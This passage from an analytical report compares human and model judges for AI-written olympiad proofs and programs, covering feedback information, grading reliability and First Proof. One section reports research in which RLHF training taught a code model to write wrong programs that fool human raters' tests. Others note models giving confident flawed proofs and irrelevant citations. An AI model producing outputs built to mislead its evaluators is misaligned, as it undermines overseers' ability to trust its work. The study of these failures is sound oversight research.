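The person contributes remarkably little information to this loop. There are 5 × 4 = 20 ways to name a best and a different worst attempt out of five. Identifying one of 20 possibilities takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The final choice has five possibilities, or about 2.3 bits. Over three turns, the total is at most

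2 × log₂ 20 + log₂ 5 ≈ 11 bits.

This is slightly more information than two random letters of the alphabet contain. It is an upper limit because a predictable choice carries less information. For example, naming an obviously hopeless attempt as the worst adds almost no information. A model judge that names only the best attempt provides at most 7 bits over the three turns.

In the earlier example of fifteen independent attempts, a perfect choice takes at most 3.9 bits but raises success from 20% to 96%. How much a choice helps therefore depends on what the person knows and what the model has written. The judges in the olympiad experiments had information beyond the attempts themselves, which affects how to interpret their 70% accuracy on the IMO problems.

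A preference can't supply an idea that is missing from every attempt. Other kinds of feedback carry more information, but they also ask more of the person:

| Feedback on five attempts | Most it can carry | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Best only | 2.3 bits | Find one attempt at least as good as the rest |
| Best and worst | 4.3 bits | Find both extremes |
| Full ranking | 6.9 bits | Put all five in order |
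| A mark from 0 to 7 for each | 15 bits | Judge each attempt against a fixed standard |
| A written error | Roughly 100 bits for 100 letters | Find a fault and describe it |

The figure for written errors assumes that ordinary English carries about one bit per letter. Much of that may be politeness or repetition, so the useful information can be far less.

Ranking all the attempts takes only a little more effort than naming the best and worst. If a person compares two attempts at a time, finding the best of five takes four comparisons, finding both the best and the worst can take six, and ranking all five can take seven. The extra information would be useless in the loop of Yu and colleagues, though, because the prompt has room for only two attempts.

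With marks, the person can reject a whole batch and can also compare attempts from different turns, which can show that the second batch is worse than the first. But marks are reliable only if the person keeps to the same standard throughout. The person may be able to tell that one proof is better than another without knowing whether either deserves a 3 or a 5.

In every case, reading the attempts takes much more work than reporting the judgement. In a run with B = 5 and T = 3, the person assesses fifteen attempts at one problem. Five trials of each of the six IMO problems bring the total to 450 attempts.

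The same pairwise choices can come with written reasons. *Feedback Descent* (2025) pairs comparisons with textual explanations at inference time, so the model learns which direction to change in as well as which candidate won. Its tasks include improving a drawing of a unicorn. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (2025) has a language model explain why a chosen response beat a rejected one before the response is revised. The explanation may help the model use a preference, but an explanation written by the model adds no information from the person who made the choice, and it may give a reason that had nothing to do with that choice.

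### Written corrections to programs

The best evidence on human explanations comes from programming. In *ELABORATION* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), five computer science graduate students helped GPT-4 Turbo with 300 problems from the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder, 100 at each of three difficulty levels. All the problems were too recent for the model to have seen them in training. The dataset excluded the hardest contest problems.

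GPT-4 Turbo first tried to correct its programs using compiler messages and comments from another model, o1-mini. The students then described errors in writing, without editing the code, until the program was correct or ten rounds had passed. After the experiment, annotators labelled the actual errors in the programs.

| | Errors reported that were real (precision) | Real errors reported (recall) | Problems solved before | Problems solved after |
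|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic debugging | 23% | 40% | 33% | 38% |
| Human debugging | 81% | 71% | 38% | 62% |

The last two columns show pass@1, the share of problems for which the single program tested passes every test case. Human debugging started from the output of automatic debugging, so the 62% reflects both. On the hardest third of the problems, the students raised the share solved from 8% to 29%.

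GPT-4 Turbo could usually fix an error when given an accurate description of it. It corrected 87% of the errors that students described accurately and 75% of those that the automatic system described accurately. Most of the difference between student-guided and automatic debugging therefore seems to come from finding the errors. With only a preference, the model has to find the errors itself, which it did poorly in this study's automatic condition.

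However, the students had considerable help in producing the gain of 24 percentage points. They could search the internet and use the study's dataset, which included correct solutions. The process also stopped as soon as a program passed the tests, so the students never had to decide whether it was finished.

A separate experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests how much access to solutions matters. They had o1-mini simulate two kinds of human helper for a range of language models. A simulated student, working from its own knowledge, raised average pass@1 on new problems by 3.1 percentage points, while a simulated teacher with the full dataset raised it by 9.3. The difference might not be threefold with real people, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole gain to the form of the feedback.

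The students sent an average of 3.4 messages on each easy problem, 5.1 on each medium one and 6.9 on each hard one, or about 1,540 in total. They solved 72 more problems than automatic debugging had, or about one for every 21 messages. Each student received $150, so the payments come to $2.50 per problem, or about $10 per additional solution. Experienced olympiad competitors would probably cost much more.

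### Hints from a tutor

A hint gives a model more information than a preference but less than a full correction. In *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested hints on 15 USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) problems that neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 had solved with any of the study's automatic methods. A human tutor discussed each problem with the model, pointing out errors and giving small hints. The tutor had the solutions but had to follow rules against giving too much away. GPT-4 solved 13 of the 15 problems, while GPT-3.5 solved none.

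*Can Multi-turn Self-refined Single Agent LMs with Retrieval Solve Hard Coding Problems?* (Hosain and Morol, 2025) repeated the idea with OpenAI's o1 on problems from the International Collegiate Programming Contest. With hints, o1 solved 17 of 18. People sometimes attribute this result to the USACO study, which used different problems, models and tutors.

The starting score on the 18 problems was zero because Hosain and Morol included only problems that GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1 had all failed with every automatic method. The jump from 0% to 94% therefore doesn't measure the improvement to expect on contest problems in general. The 18 are also probably a small fraction of the problems o1 couldn't solve, since its best automatic method still failed on about 147 of the 254 problems in the collection.

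Choosing problems that the model has already failed can also make any later attempt look good, because some of the failures were bad luck. That is unlikely to account for 17 successes here, because the model had failed with ten automatic methods, including some that let it revise its program after seeing test results, and it could write only three programs in each tutoring session. Additional sessions with no hints, only an instruction to try again, would have shown how much the tutors added.

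The tutors couldn't give the model the right algorithm, identify the exact faulty lines or explain the problem. They could mention a general concept or data structure, say roughly where the code went wrong, and work through a sample case. In one problem, the program had to decide whether two-cell tiles could cover the damaged cells of a two-row floor in exactly one way. After o1's first program failed, the tutor suggested that o1 check its understanding on a sample. One damaged cell in the bottom row had undamaged cells on both sides, so its tile had to be vertical. That left five damaged cells on the left, an odd number that two-cell tiles can't cover. o1 worked through the sample, concluded that there was no solution, and then wrote a program that passed.

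The tutor didn't tell o1 what the error was, but chose an example likely to expose it. Picking the best and worst attempts couldn't have done that unless one of them already contained the insight. Such help also makes it harder to say who solved the problem. A hint to use a particular data structure can contain most of the solution, whereas a preference only points to work the model has already done.

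Hints of this kind require expert tutors. The tutors who worked with o1 had Codeforces ratings above 2,500, a level that few competitors reach, and they could talk to the model as long as they liked between programs. The benefit also depended on the model. Even with tutoring, GPT-4 and GPT-4o solved none of the 18 problems, although GPT-4 had solved most of the 15 in the USACO study.

All of these results come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Newer models solve many more contest problems unaided, and they may also be better at finding their own errors, which would reduce the advantage of a written correction over a bare preference. Neither tutoring study nor ELABORATION measured that advantage directly, because none of them gave the same model a preference on some runs and an explanation on others.

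## What human selection added on IMO and IOI problems

Yu and colleagues ran the best-and-worst loop on the same olympiad problems with human judges and with the model as judge. The human judges did better in both mathematics and programming, but their lead in mathematics is small enough to be due to chance, and in both subjects they had information that the model judge lacked. This seems to be the only direct comparison of its kind on competition problems as of October 2026.

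Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all the attempts, at a temperature of 0.1, and also served as the model judge. Each method had five trials per problem. The loop ran for three turns of five attempts each, so the single-turn selection methods could use fifteen attempts at once to match its token budget.

The human judges were three volunteers who had each won a gold medal in a national-level olympiad in mathematics, physics or informatics. The paper doesn't report how they divided the work or whether two of them ever judged the same batch, so readers can't tell how often they would have agreed.

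### Results in mathematics

The table shows how many of the five trials on each IMO 2025 problem ended in a correct solution.

| Procedure | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 8 of 30 |
| Vote among fifteen attempts | 3 | – | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 12 of 25 |
| Repeated revision of one attempt | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 16 of 30 |
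| Loop with model judge | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 18 of 30 |
| Loop with human judge | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 21 of 30 |

The loop succeeded in 70% of trials with a human judge and 60% with the model judge. It solved 13 more trials than single attempts did when a human judged, and 10 more when the model judged. Most of the improvement therefore came from writing more attempts and revising them, which doesn't require a person.

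The human judges gained four trials on Problems 1, 2 and 3 and lost one on Problem 5. Problem 6 doesn't measure the judges' relative skill, because no method ever solved it.

The human-judged loop solved an average of 4.2 of the six problems. Huang and Yang's automatic pipeline solved five with the same base model, so Gemini could reach this level without a human judge.

Yu and colleagues also report a larger lead for the human judges over the model judge, 86.7% against 73.3%, but only on Problems 1, 3 and 5, which they picked as moderately difficult. These percentages match the table's results for those problems, 13 successes out of 15 for the human judges and 11 for the model judge, so they are not separate evidence. The lead is larger mainly because this subset leaves out Problems 4 and 6, where the two judges tied.

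On the same three problems, the model judge did better with batches of five than with batches of two or eight. Yu and colleagues suggest that eight candidates may have been too many for it to compare reliably. If so, a person might have a larger advantage with bigger batches, but Yu and colleagues report human-judged results only for batches of five.

### Whether three extra successes could be chance

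Fisher's exact test can show how surprising the mathematics result would be if the judge made no difference. Across the two versions of the loop, 39 of the 60 trials succeeded. If the judge was irrelevant, any 30 of the 60 trials were equally likely to be the human-judged ones, and the probability that exactly k of those 30 were successes is

P(k) = C(39, k) × C(21, 30 − k) / C(60, 30),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The only splits more even than 21 to 18 are 20 to 19 and 19 to 20. Each has a probability of about 0.206, so the probability of a split at least as uneven as the real one is 1 − 2 × 0.206, or 0.59. A difference of three or more successes would therefore occur by chance more often than not.

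A 95% confidence interval for the human judges' lead runs from about −14 to +32 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a large benefit from human selection.

Both calculations treat the 60 trials as independent, although they come in groups of five on the same problem. An exact test that compares the judges only within each problem gives p = 0.47, but that result applies only to these six problems. For a conclusion about olympiad problems in general, the sample size is six, and two of the six were ties. On the other four, the human judges' leads were 2, 1, 1 and −1, a total of three. If each of those margins had been equally likely to favour either judge, one judge would have had a total lead of at least three half the time.

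The experiment was too small to detect a difference of this size. Because Problem 6 went unsolved, the human judges could have succeeded in at most 25 of 30 trials, and even 25 successes against 18 would give p = 0.08 in Fisher's test. If the true success rates are 70% and 60%, a study needs about 350 independent trials per judge to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. At fifteen attempts per trial, the human judges would have to read more than 5,000 proofs.

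Yu and colleagues also compared the human and model judges on six problems from the 2022 Chinese Physics Olympiad, where the human judges had 21 successes in 30 trials and the model judge had 19. Across the mathematics and physics problems together, the human judges had 42 successes in 60 trials and the model judge had 37, with p about 0.44.

### Results in programming

The programming results cover five of the six IOI 2025 tasks. Yu and colleagues left out task 5, a communication task, because Gemini could not access the required interface. Each figure is an average over five trials.

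| Procedure | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 2.3 | 27.5 | 8.4 | 25.6 | 13.2 | 76.99 |
| Fifteen attempts, model chooses | 3.6 | 24.2 | 9.6 | 39.6 | 16.4 | 93.39 |
| Fifteen attempts, test score chooses | 9.8 | 59.1 | 32.0 | 57.2 | 26.6 | 184.74 |
| Loop with model judge | 5.4 | 60.5 | 18.0 | 63.8 | 24.0 | 171.71 |
| Loop with human judge | 12.6 | 75.1 | 25.6 | 65.4 | 42.8 | 221.53 |

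The human judges led the model judge by about 50 points in total and were ahead on every task. Chance is a much less likely explanation in programming than in mathematics. If the trials were independent, the paper's standard deviations for each task's scores give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21 to 78 points for the lead. Five tasks from one contest are still a narrow basis for predicting results at another.

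The model-judged loop again added more than the human judge did. Going from a single attempt to the loop added 95 points, and replacing the model judge with a human added another 50.

On Task 2, scores with the model judge varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 14.2, while scores with human judges were close to 75 every time. The human judges may have been better at keeping a good program once Gemini had written one. On Task 6, scores with the model judge stayed near 24 in every trial, while scores with human judges averaged 42.8. Even picking the highest-scoring of fifteen independent programs gave only 26.6, so the later turns of the human-judged loop must have produced better programs than a single large batch usually contained.

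The human-judged loop also scored 37 points more than single-turn selection by test score, which Yu and colleagues report as a 19.9% improvement. This doesn't show that people choose better than tests, because the human-judged loop had three turns and the test-score selection had one. Extra turns help on their own, since with Gemini judging in both cases, the three-turn loop scored 78 points more than a single batch of fifteen programs.

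Even with a human judge, the total was below the contest's bronze cutoff of 252 points, although contestants could also score on a sixth task.

### What the human judges had that the model lacked

Yu and colleagues gave the human judges the standard answers to the mathematics problems, while Gemini had to choose without them. Judges first checked an attempt's final answer and examined the key steps of the reasoning only if that answer was correct.

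An answer key can make selection much easier. If 40% of attempts end in the right answer and 60% in the same wrong one, a majority vote among five attempts is right only 32% of the time. A judge with the key can pick the right answer whenever at least one of the five attempts has it, which happens 92% of the time. The key also influences later turns, because when the judge picks an attempt for its correct answer, the next prompt shows the model that answer as part of the better attempt.

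Using the key this way doesn't require a gold medallist. A program could have discarded the attempts whose final answers didn't match the key, leaving Gemini to choose among the rest. Without such a test, the effect of knowing the answer can't be separated from the effect of a person judging the reasoning.

The paper's phrase "standard answers" could mean final answers or complete solutions. If the key had only final answers, it would have been less useful on Problem 2, which asks only for a proof. Complete solutions would have helped the judges with the proofs as well.

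For the programming tasks, the human judges compiled Gemini's programs and ran them on test cases that fit each subtask's constraints, while the model judge could only read the code. In the single-turn results, choosing among fifteen programs by test score earned 91 points more than having Gemini choose by reading them. That gap is nearly twice the human judges' lead in the loop, so access to test results could explain the whole lead.

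To find out, Yu and colleagues would have needed to run the same three turns with a program choosing the best and worst attempts by their test results. They did not report such a run for the IOI tasks. They also did not say where the judges' test cases came from. If these were the official tests, the judges chose attempts using the same tests that determined the final score.

A person could still add information that the test results lack. One program might earn a few points by trying every possibility but could never be made fast enough for the larger subtasks, while another might have the right algorithm and score zero because of a small bug. An experienced competitor might recognise the second program as the better starting point for the next turn, despite its lower score.

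The model judge was also a weak baseline. Its prompt contained all five candidates and told it to output only the number of the best one. For mathematics problems, the prompt also told it to choose the lowest-numbered candidate if several were equally good. It made each choice once, without comparing candidates in pairs. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) found that averaging separate judgements of each proof improved automatic selection, with gains up to 32 judgements per proof. Separate judgements and pairwise tournaments each did best on some combinations of model and dataset. Either method would have been a stronger baseline for the human judges.

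The model-judged loop also used a random bad example instead of the worst attempt. Asking Gemini to pick the worst attempt too would have removed this difference with almost no extra work.

Experts graded the mathematics solutions, but Yu and colleagues don't say whether the same people had chosen them, or whether the graders knew which judge had made each choice. If the same people did both, anyone who missed a gap when choosing a proof may well have missed it again when grading, which would have raised the human-judged score but not the others.

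### A score in place of the person

Yu and colleagues replaced the human judge with an automatic score in their robotics experiments. The program that had the robots' true scores beat the volunteers on four of the five harder tasks.

Most of those leads were small compared with the variation between runs. The clearest was about 2.7 standard errors, for one of the two robot hands. On the other three tasks, the leads were between 0.3 and 1.7 standard errors. The results suggest that judging by an accurate score can work at least as well as having a person judge from videos, and that the people in this experiment mainly provided an imperfect estimate of that score.

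The IOI tasks may differ from the robotics tasks. The robotics program chose candidates with the same measure that determined the final result, while a selector in a programming contest has only its own tests, which may miss failures that the official tests catch. The human judges could also read and run Gemini's code, so they had more information than volunteers estimating a robot's speed by eye. No comparable score exists for proofs in ordinary prose.

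### A model judge with reference material

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse case, in which a model judge has the reference material. Their dataset, ProofBench, contains 145 problems from six mathematics competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the IMO, the USAMO and the university-level Putnam. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem, and human experts marked all 435 proofs from 0 to 7.

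For each problem, the experts had reference solutions and a marking scheme that listed what earns or loses points. Gemini wrote the schemes from the reference solutions, and experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality. The experts used the schemes as a guide and could give full credit to a valid proof that took a different approach.

Ma and colleagues then had several models mark the same proofs with different amounts of this material. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro are the most relevant here because it was the judge in the olympiad loop:

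| Material given to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average error in points | Marks within one point of the experts' | Agreement on ranking (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 2.11 | 37% | 0.32 |
| Plus reference solution | 1.91 | 40% | 0.41 |
| Plus marking scheme | 1.14 | 70% | 0.49 |
| Plus both | 1.34 | 63% | 0.53 |

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they put every pair in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. The τ column is the most important one for selection, because a judge that is equally generous to every proof can still pick the best one. Gemini's τ was about two-thirds higher with both kinds of reference material than with neither, so information alone can make the same judge considerably better at ranking proofs. The reference solution alone helped less than the marking scheme alone, so giving the model judge the standard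 answers might not have been enough to match the human judges.

Without reference material, the models usually graded too generously. OpenAI's o3, the most accurate grader in the study, gave poor proofs (those the experts marked from 0 to 2) an average of 1.7 points more without the material than with it. Without the material, o3 graded one proof from the 2022 Putnam as essentially correct and gave it 7 points. With the material, it identified a central inequality that fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point.

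Ma and colleagues combined the best settings into a grader called ProofGrader. It has o3 mark a proof five times using the reference solution and marking scheme, then takes the median mark. Its marks differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average.

They tested it as a selector on a separate set of proofs. For each of 29 competition problems from 2025, o3 wrote sixteen proofs, and human experts marked all 464. Each selection method picked one proof per problem, and its result was the average expert mark of the proofs it picked:

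| Selector | Average mark out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Naive grader (o3 labels each proof correct or incorrect) | 2.48 |
| ProofGrader | 4.14 |
| Human oracle | 4.62 |

ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the naive grader and the human oracle. It also did better than a knockout tournament and an all-pairs tournament judged by o3. Part of its advantage over the naive grader came from its finer scale, since a single label can't distinguish a proof worth 5 points from one worth 7. The reference material also helped, since o3 chose noticeably worse proofs when it marked from 0 to 7 without it.

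### Why the human oracle is a ceiling

No expert selected proofs in this test, although Ma and colleagues describe ProofGrader as on par with experts at selection. The human oracle is a calculation that takes the proof with the highest expert mark in each batch and scores it with that same mark. It is therefore a ceiling, like oracle accuracy, which Dekoninck and colleagues call pass@n.

A second person choosing from the same sixteen proofs would probably score lower than the oracle, because experts' marks are partly a matter of judgement. Suppose all sixteen proofs are worth 4 points, and an expert is equally likely to give each one a 3, a 4 or a 5. The highest of the sixteen marks is almost certain to be a 5, so the oracle scores 5. A second expert who marks the proofs independently will also choose one they gave a 5, but the first expert's mark for that proof will be 4 on average. The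 second expert therefore scores one point less than the oracle, despite being equally good at marking.

The real difference would be smaller than in this example. The sixteen proofs vary in quality, so two experts would often prefer the same ones. Two experts marked half of the proofs and resolved their disagreements by discussion, which made the marks more consistent. When more than one expert marked a ProofBench proof, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. A second person would probably have scored somewhat below 4.62, but it is unknown whether they would have beaten ProofGrader's 4.14.

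ProofGrader had the advantage of using the same marking schemes as the experts whose marks determined its score. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 newly generated schemes, the average error of a single marking rose from 0.96 points to between 1.16 and 1.20. The experts could also see an AI-generated judgement of each proof while marking it, which may have brought their marks closer to a model's.

These results make it plausible that a model judge with the same information as the human judges would have matched them in the olympiad loop. They don't prove it, because ProofGrader used a different base model, had detailed marking schemes and never guided later turns. A judge that relies on an official solution also couldn't help a contestant during a competition, because the solution isn't available until afterwards.

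### Later comparisons

No later study seems to have repeated the comparison between human and model judges on competition problems, whether or not both had the same information. The closest studies involving people, such as the programming study by Yang and colleagues, measured the effect of written corrections to a program, so they can't show how well people choose among several programs.

Newer work on selection has focused on giving automatic judges better evidence. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge a program from its source code and the problem statement, and to support a negative verdict with a counterexample, an input on which the program should fail. Running the program on that input tests the claim without using an official submission. They evaluated the model on programs that people and language models wrote for the 2026 USA Computing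 Olympiad. After training, it found counterexamples for 63% of incorrect programs, up from 41%, and its verdicts were 87% accurate, up from 71%. Such a judge would have some of the evidence that the human judges got by running Gemini's programs.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) extends the submission loop of Nemotron-Cascade to 40 programs per round and adds lessons from subtasks on which the model has scored well. The loop uses feedback from test results instead of a human judge, so it resembles the version that Yu and colleagues left out of their experiment. But it uses a different model, many more programs and the official judge, so its score can't be compared directly with 221.53.

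Li (2026) argues in *Interaction Scaling* that repeated interaction improves results in a way that longer reasoning and additional samples do not, but that the effect is visible only when both the feedback and the measure of success are grounded. If this also applies to olympiad programming, the test results may have been an essential part of what the human judges contributed. A fair comparison would give the model judge the same test results.

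## How reliably people check long proofs and programs

Without a reference answer, a person choosing among attempts has to find errors by reading or testing them. Experts who grade olympiad proofs agree about nine times in ten, but they usually have an official solution for comparison. Students given ten minutes to check a program made far more mistakes. Referees have also disagreed about many AI-written proofs of research-level results.

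### What a rater has to check

One invalid step makes a proof invalid, so a rater has to check every step. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 52 annotators do this for 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad-level problems. For each step, the annotators checked the calculation and whether the conclusion followed from what came before. If the step used a known theorem, they had to confirm that the theorem's conditions held and that the model had applied it correctly. If the model wrote that a second case was similar to the first, they had to work through the second case to check.

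An error can also lie in how a proof combines two correct statements, and a reader who checks each statement separately will miss it. In one proof that Dekoninck and colleagues describe, DeepSeek-R1 showed that a sum S is at least 3 − T/3, where T is another sum, and that T is at least 3. It then substituted 3 for T and concluded that S is at least 2. This doesn't follow, because 3 − T/3 gets smaller as T gets larger. If T were 6, for example, the first inequality would guarantee only that S is at least 1.

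Omissions are harder to spot because there may be no faulty line to find. A proof can handle three cases correctly and omit a fourth. In another example from Dekoninck and colleagues, Grok 3 Mini had to prove a statement about all acute triangles but gave no general argument. It checked the equilateral triangle and a few numerical examples, attributed the discrepancies to rounding, and concluded that the statement always held.

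Running a program exposes a fault only if the rater thinks of an input on which it fails. A C++ program that averages two 32-bit integers as (a + b) / 2 is right for every small example a rater is likely to try, but it overflows when the sum exceeds 2,147,483,647. Other programs give correct answers but take too long on the largest inputs. At the IOI, a single failed case can reduce a subtask score to zero.

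A solution can be mostly right and still fail as a proof. Annotators in the study by Pandit and colleagues marked 58% of the 1,860 steps correct, but only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct. Part of the difference comes from the marking rules, which counted any step that relied on an earlier error as wrong.

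Checking at this level of detail is slow, even though the annotators had official solutions, internet access, mathematical software and language models. A solution took 90 minutes to grade on average and another 63 minutes to review, and the longest took up to four hours. At 90 minutes each, grading the fifteen attempts in one run of the best-and-worst loop would take more than 22 hours. A rater who only wants the best attempt can stop reading a bad one at its first serious error, but has to read a correct one to the end.

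### Why false acceptance matters most

A rater who rejects a correct attempt may still find another in the batch, but accepting and submitting a wrong one ends the search. As correct attempts become rarer, a larger share of the accepted attempts are wrong.

Let c be the share of attempts that are correct, a the chance that the rater accepts a correct attempt, and f the chance that the rater accepts a wrong one. Then

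share of accepted attempts that are wrong = (1 − c)f / (ca + (1 − c)f).

The table assumes that the rater accepts 95% of correct attempts.

| Attempts that are correct | Wrong among accepted, if f = 5% | Wrong among accepted, if f = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 24% |
| 20% | 17% | 56% |
| 10% | 32% | 74% |
| 5% | 50% | 86% |
| 1% | 84% | 97% |

In the row for 5%, 50 of 1,000 attempts are correct and 950 are wrong. A rater who is right 95% of the time accepts about 48 of the correct attempts and about 48 of the wrong ones, so an accepted attempt is as likely to be wrong as right. The rater is as accurate as in the first row, but there are many more wrong attempts to accept by mistake.

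Pandit and colleagues' results for model judges show the same effect. GPT-5 accepted only 6% of the flawed solutions, but because flawed solutions outnumbered correct ones by almost four to one, 10 of the 46 solutions it accepted were flawed. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 41% of the flawed solutions, and 65 of the 106 solutions it accepted were flawed.

Larger batches give the rater more chances to accept a wrong attempt. Suppose that a batch has one correct attempt and fourteen wrong ones, and that the rater falsely accepts 5% of wrong attempts, independently of each other. The rater will accept at least one wrong attempt in 51% of such batches, and must then choose between attempts that all look right. Picking the most convincing one doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining wrong attempts are those whose errors are hardest to see.

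### How often expert graders agree

Three recent datasets show how experts grade AI-written solutions to competition problems:

| | Open Proof Corpus | ProofBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders | 13 former IMO contestants or finalists in national selection | 5 with Putnam or national olympiad experience | 52, of whom 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field |
| Scale | Correct or incorrect | 0 to 7 | Each step correct or incorrect |
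| Reference material | Official solution, where available | Solutions and a marking scheme | Official solution |
| Further readings | Second grader for about 10% of proofs | More than one grader for 41% of proofs | Three rounds of review for every solution |
| Agreement | 90.4% | 87.5% within one point | Reviewers resolved disagreements |

Dekoninck and colleagues use their agreement rate to estimate how often a single grader is wrong. If each grader errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

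0.904 = (1 − p)² + p².

This gives p of about 5%. The agreement is well above chance. About 43% of the proofs in the corpus are correct, and two people who each marked that share correct at random would agree about 51% of the time.

The estimate treats both kinds of mistake as equally likely, but the graders seem to have erred mainly by accepting flawed proofs. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one grader had overlooked an error. If the graders never rejected a correct proof, each would have to accept about 9% of flawed proofs to produce the same amount of disagreement. At that rate, if one attempt in ten were correct, 46% of the accepted attempts would be wrong.

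Even 9% could be too low, because two graders who miss the same error count as agreeing.

*When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) describes a similar pattern in proofs by students. Graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on the quality of a solution 86.67% of the time, and when they disagreed, it was often because one of them had missed an error.

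Some disagreements arise because graders apply different standards. Graders for the Open Proof Corpus were to accept any proof worth at least 5 points out of 7, which allowed a small computational slip or an easily handled missing case. They were to reject a proof that described a difficult step as trivial, left out long algebra or generalised from a pattern without proving it. The annotators for Pandit and colleagues accepted no errors. A proof with a small slip could therefore be marked correct in the first dataset and incorrect in the second.

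The five ProofBench graders held a calibration phase to settle such borderline cases before they started grading. Even so, two graders whose marks agree within one point can prefer different attempts. If one gives two proofs 5 and 6 and the other gives them 6 and 5, they would submit different proofs.

These figures probably overstate how well a person could check proofs without help, because all three projects provided reference solutions. Yu and colleagues' volunteers had similar help.

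### Ten minutes to check a program

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train a model to win human approval, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Raters in this study had less time and less help.

In a pilot study, raters checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. To approximate human approval, Wen and colleagues therefore trained a small programming model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward matched the raters' later judgements almost as closely as those judgements matched each other.

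Ten students experienced in Python then judged programs for 250 problems, some written by the model before this training and some after. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They didn't know which version of the model had written each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
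| Wrong programs that raters accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of programs the raters approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after the model was trained, although the share that were correct barely changed. Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, because the raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (about 558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten raters made more mistakes on these programs, but with so few raters, the increase was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

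Incorrect programs from the original model usually failed the first test a rater wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater tried but 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters had to rely on their tests instead of following the logic.

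These are old results on a small model, so the error rates may not apply to current reasoning models. Those rates also depend on the training signal. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for true correctness instead, its programs improved and its mistakes misled raters far less often. Developers can also reward correctness wherever they have good tests.

Selection involves no training, but it can still favour programs that happen to pass the rater's few simple tests. The judges in the IOI experiment used test cases that fit each subtask's constraints, which should have caught more errors than the students' tests did.

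### Preference for fluent wrong answers

There is little direct evidence that people prefer fluent wrong answers in olympiad mathematics or programming. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed responses that were assertive, flattering or long-winded. The study of long-winded responses is the closest to this subject because it compared ChatGPT's answers to software questions with those on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

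In one experiment, researchers trained a model to answer questions about long passages, using a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose the better of two responses. Raters, who had three minutes per answer, accepted 46.7% of the model's wrong answers before this training and 70.2% afterwards, while its accuracy barely improved. This suggests that voters rewarded persuasive writing as well as correct answers. The evidence is indirect, because checking an argument about a passage is different from checking a proof.

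Model-written proofs give raters many chances to make this mistake. Dekoninck and colleagues found that models admitted they couldn't solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and all but five of the admissions came from OpenAI's o3. In more than fifteen solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same geometry problem from the 2004 IMO shortlist when it appeared to be stuck, often on problems that had nothing to do with geometry. A rater who took the precise citation as a sign of care would have been misled.

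Poor writing can also lead raters to pass over a correct proof. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that some correct AI proofs of research-level results were so strange or clumsy that mathematicians needed hours to decipher them. A hurried rater might well choose a clear but wrong proof over one of these.

### OpenAI's First Proof submissions

Those proofs came from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on mathematicians' unpublished research results. Unlike olympiad problems, these have solutions that few people have the background to check. For the first round, in February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten questions in *First Proof* (2026) whose answers they knew but kept encrypted. AI companies and the public had about a week to solve them.

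Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that AI systems produced confident proofs for all ten problems in the organisers' own trials, but only two were correct. Many outside submissions looked credible at first, but experts began to question several almost as soon as the organisers released the answers.

OpenAI reports in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that, for some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts to present. Staff also sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising. After experts commented on some proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. They also passed material between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting.

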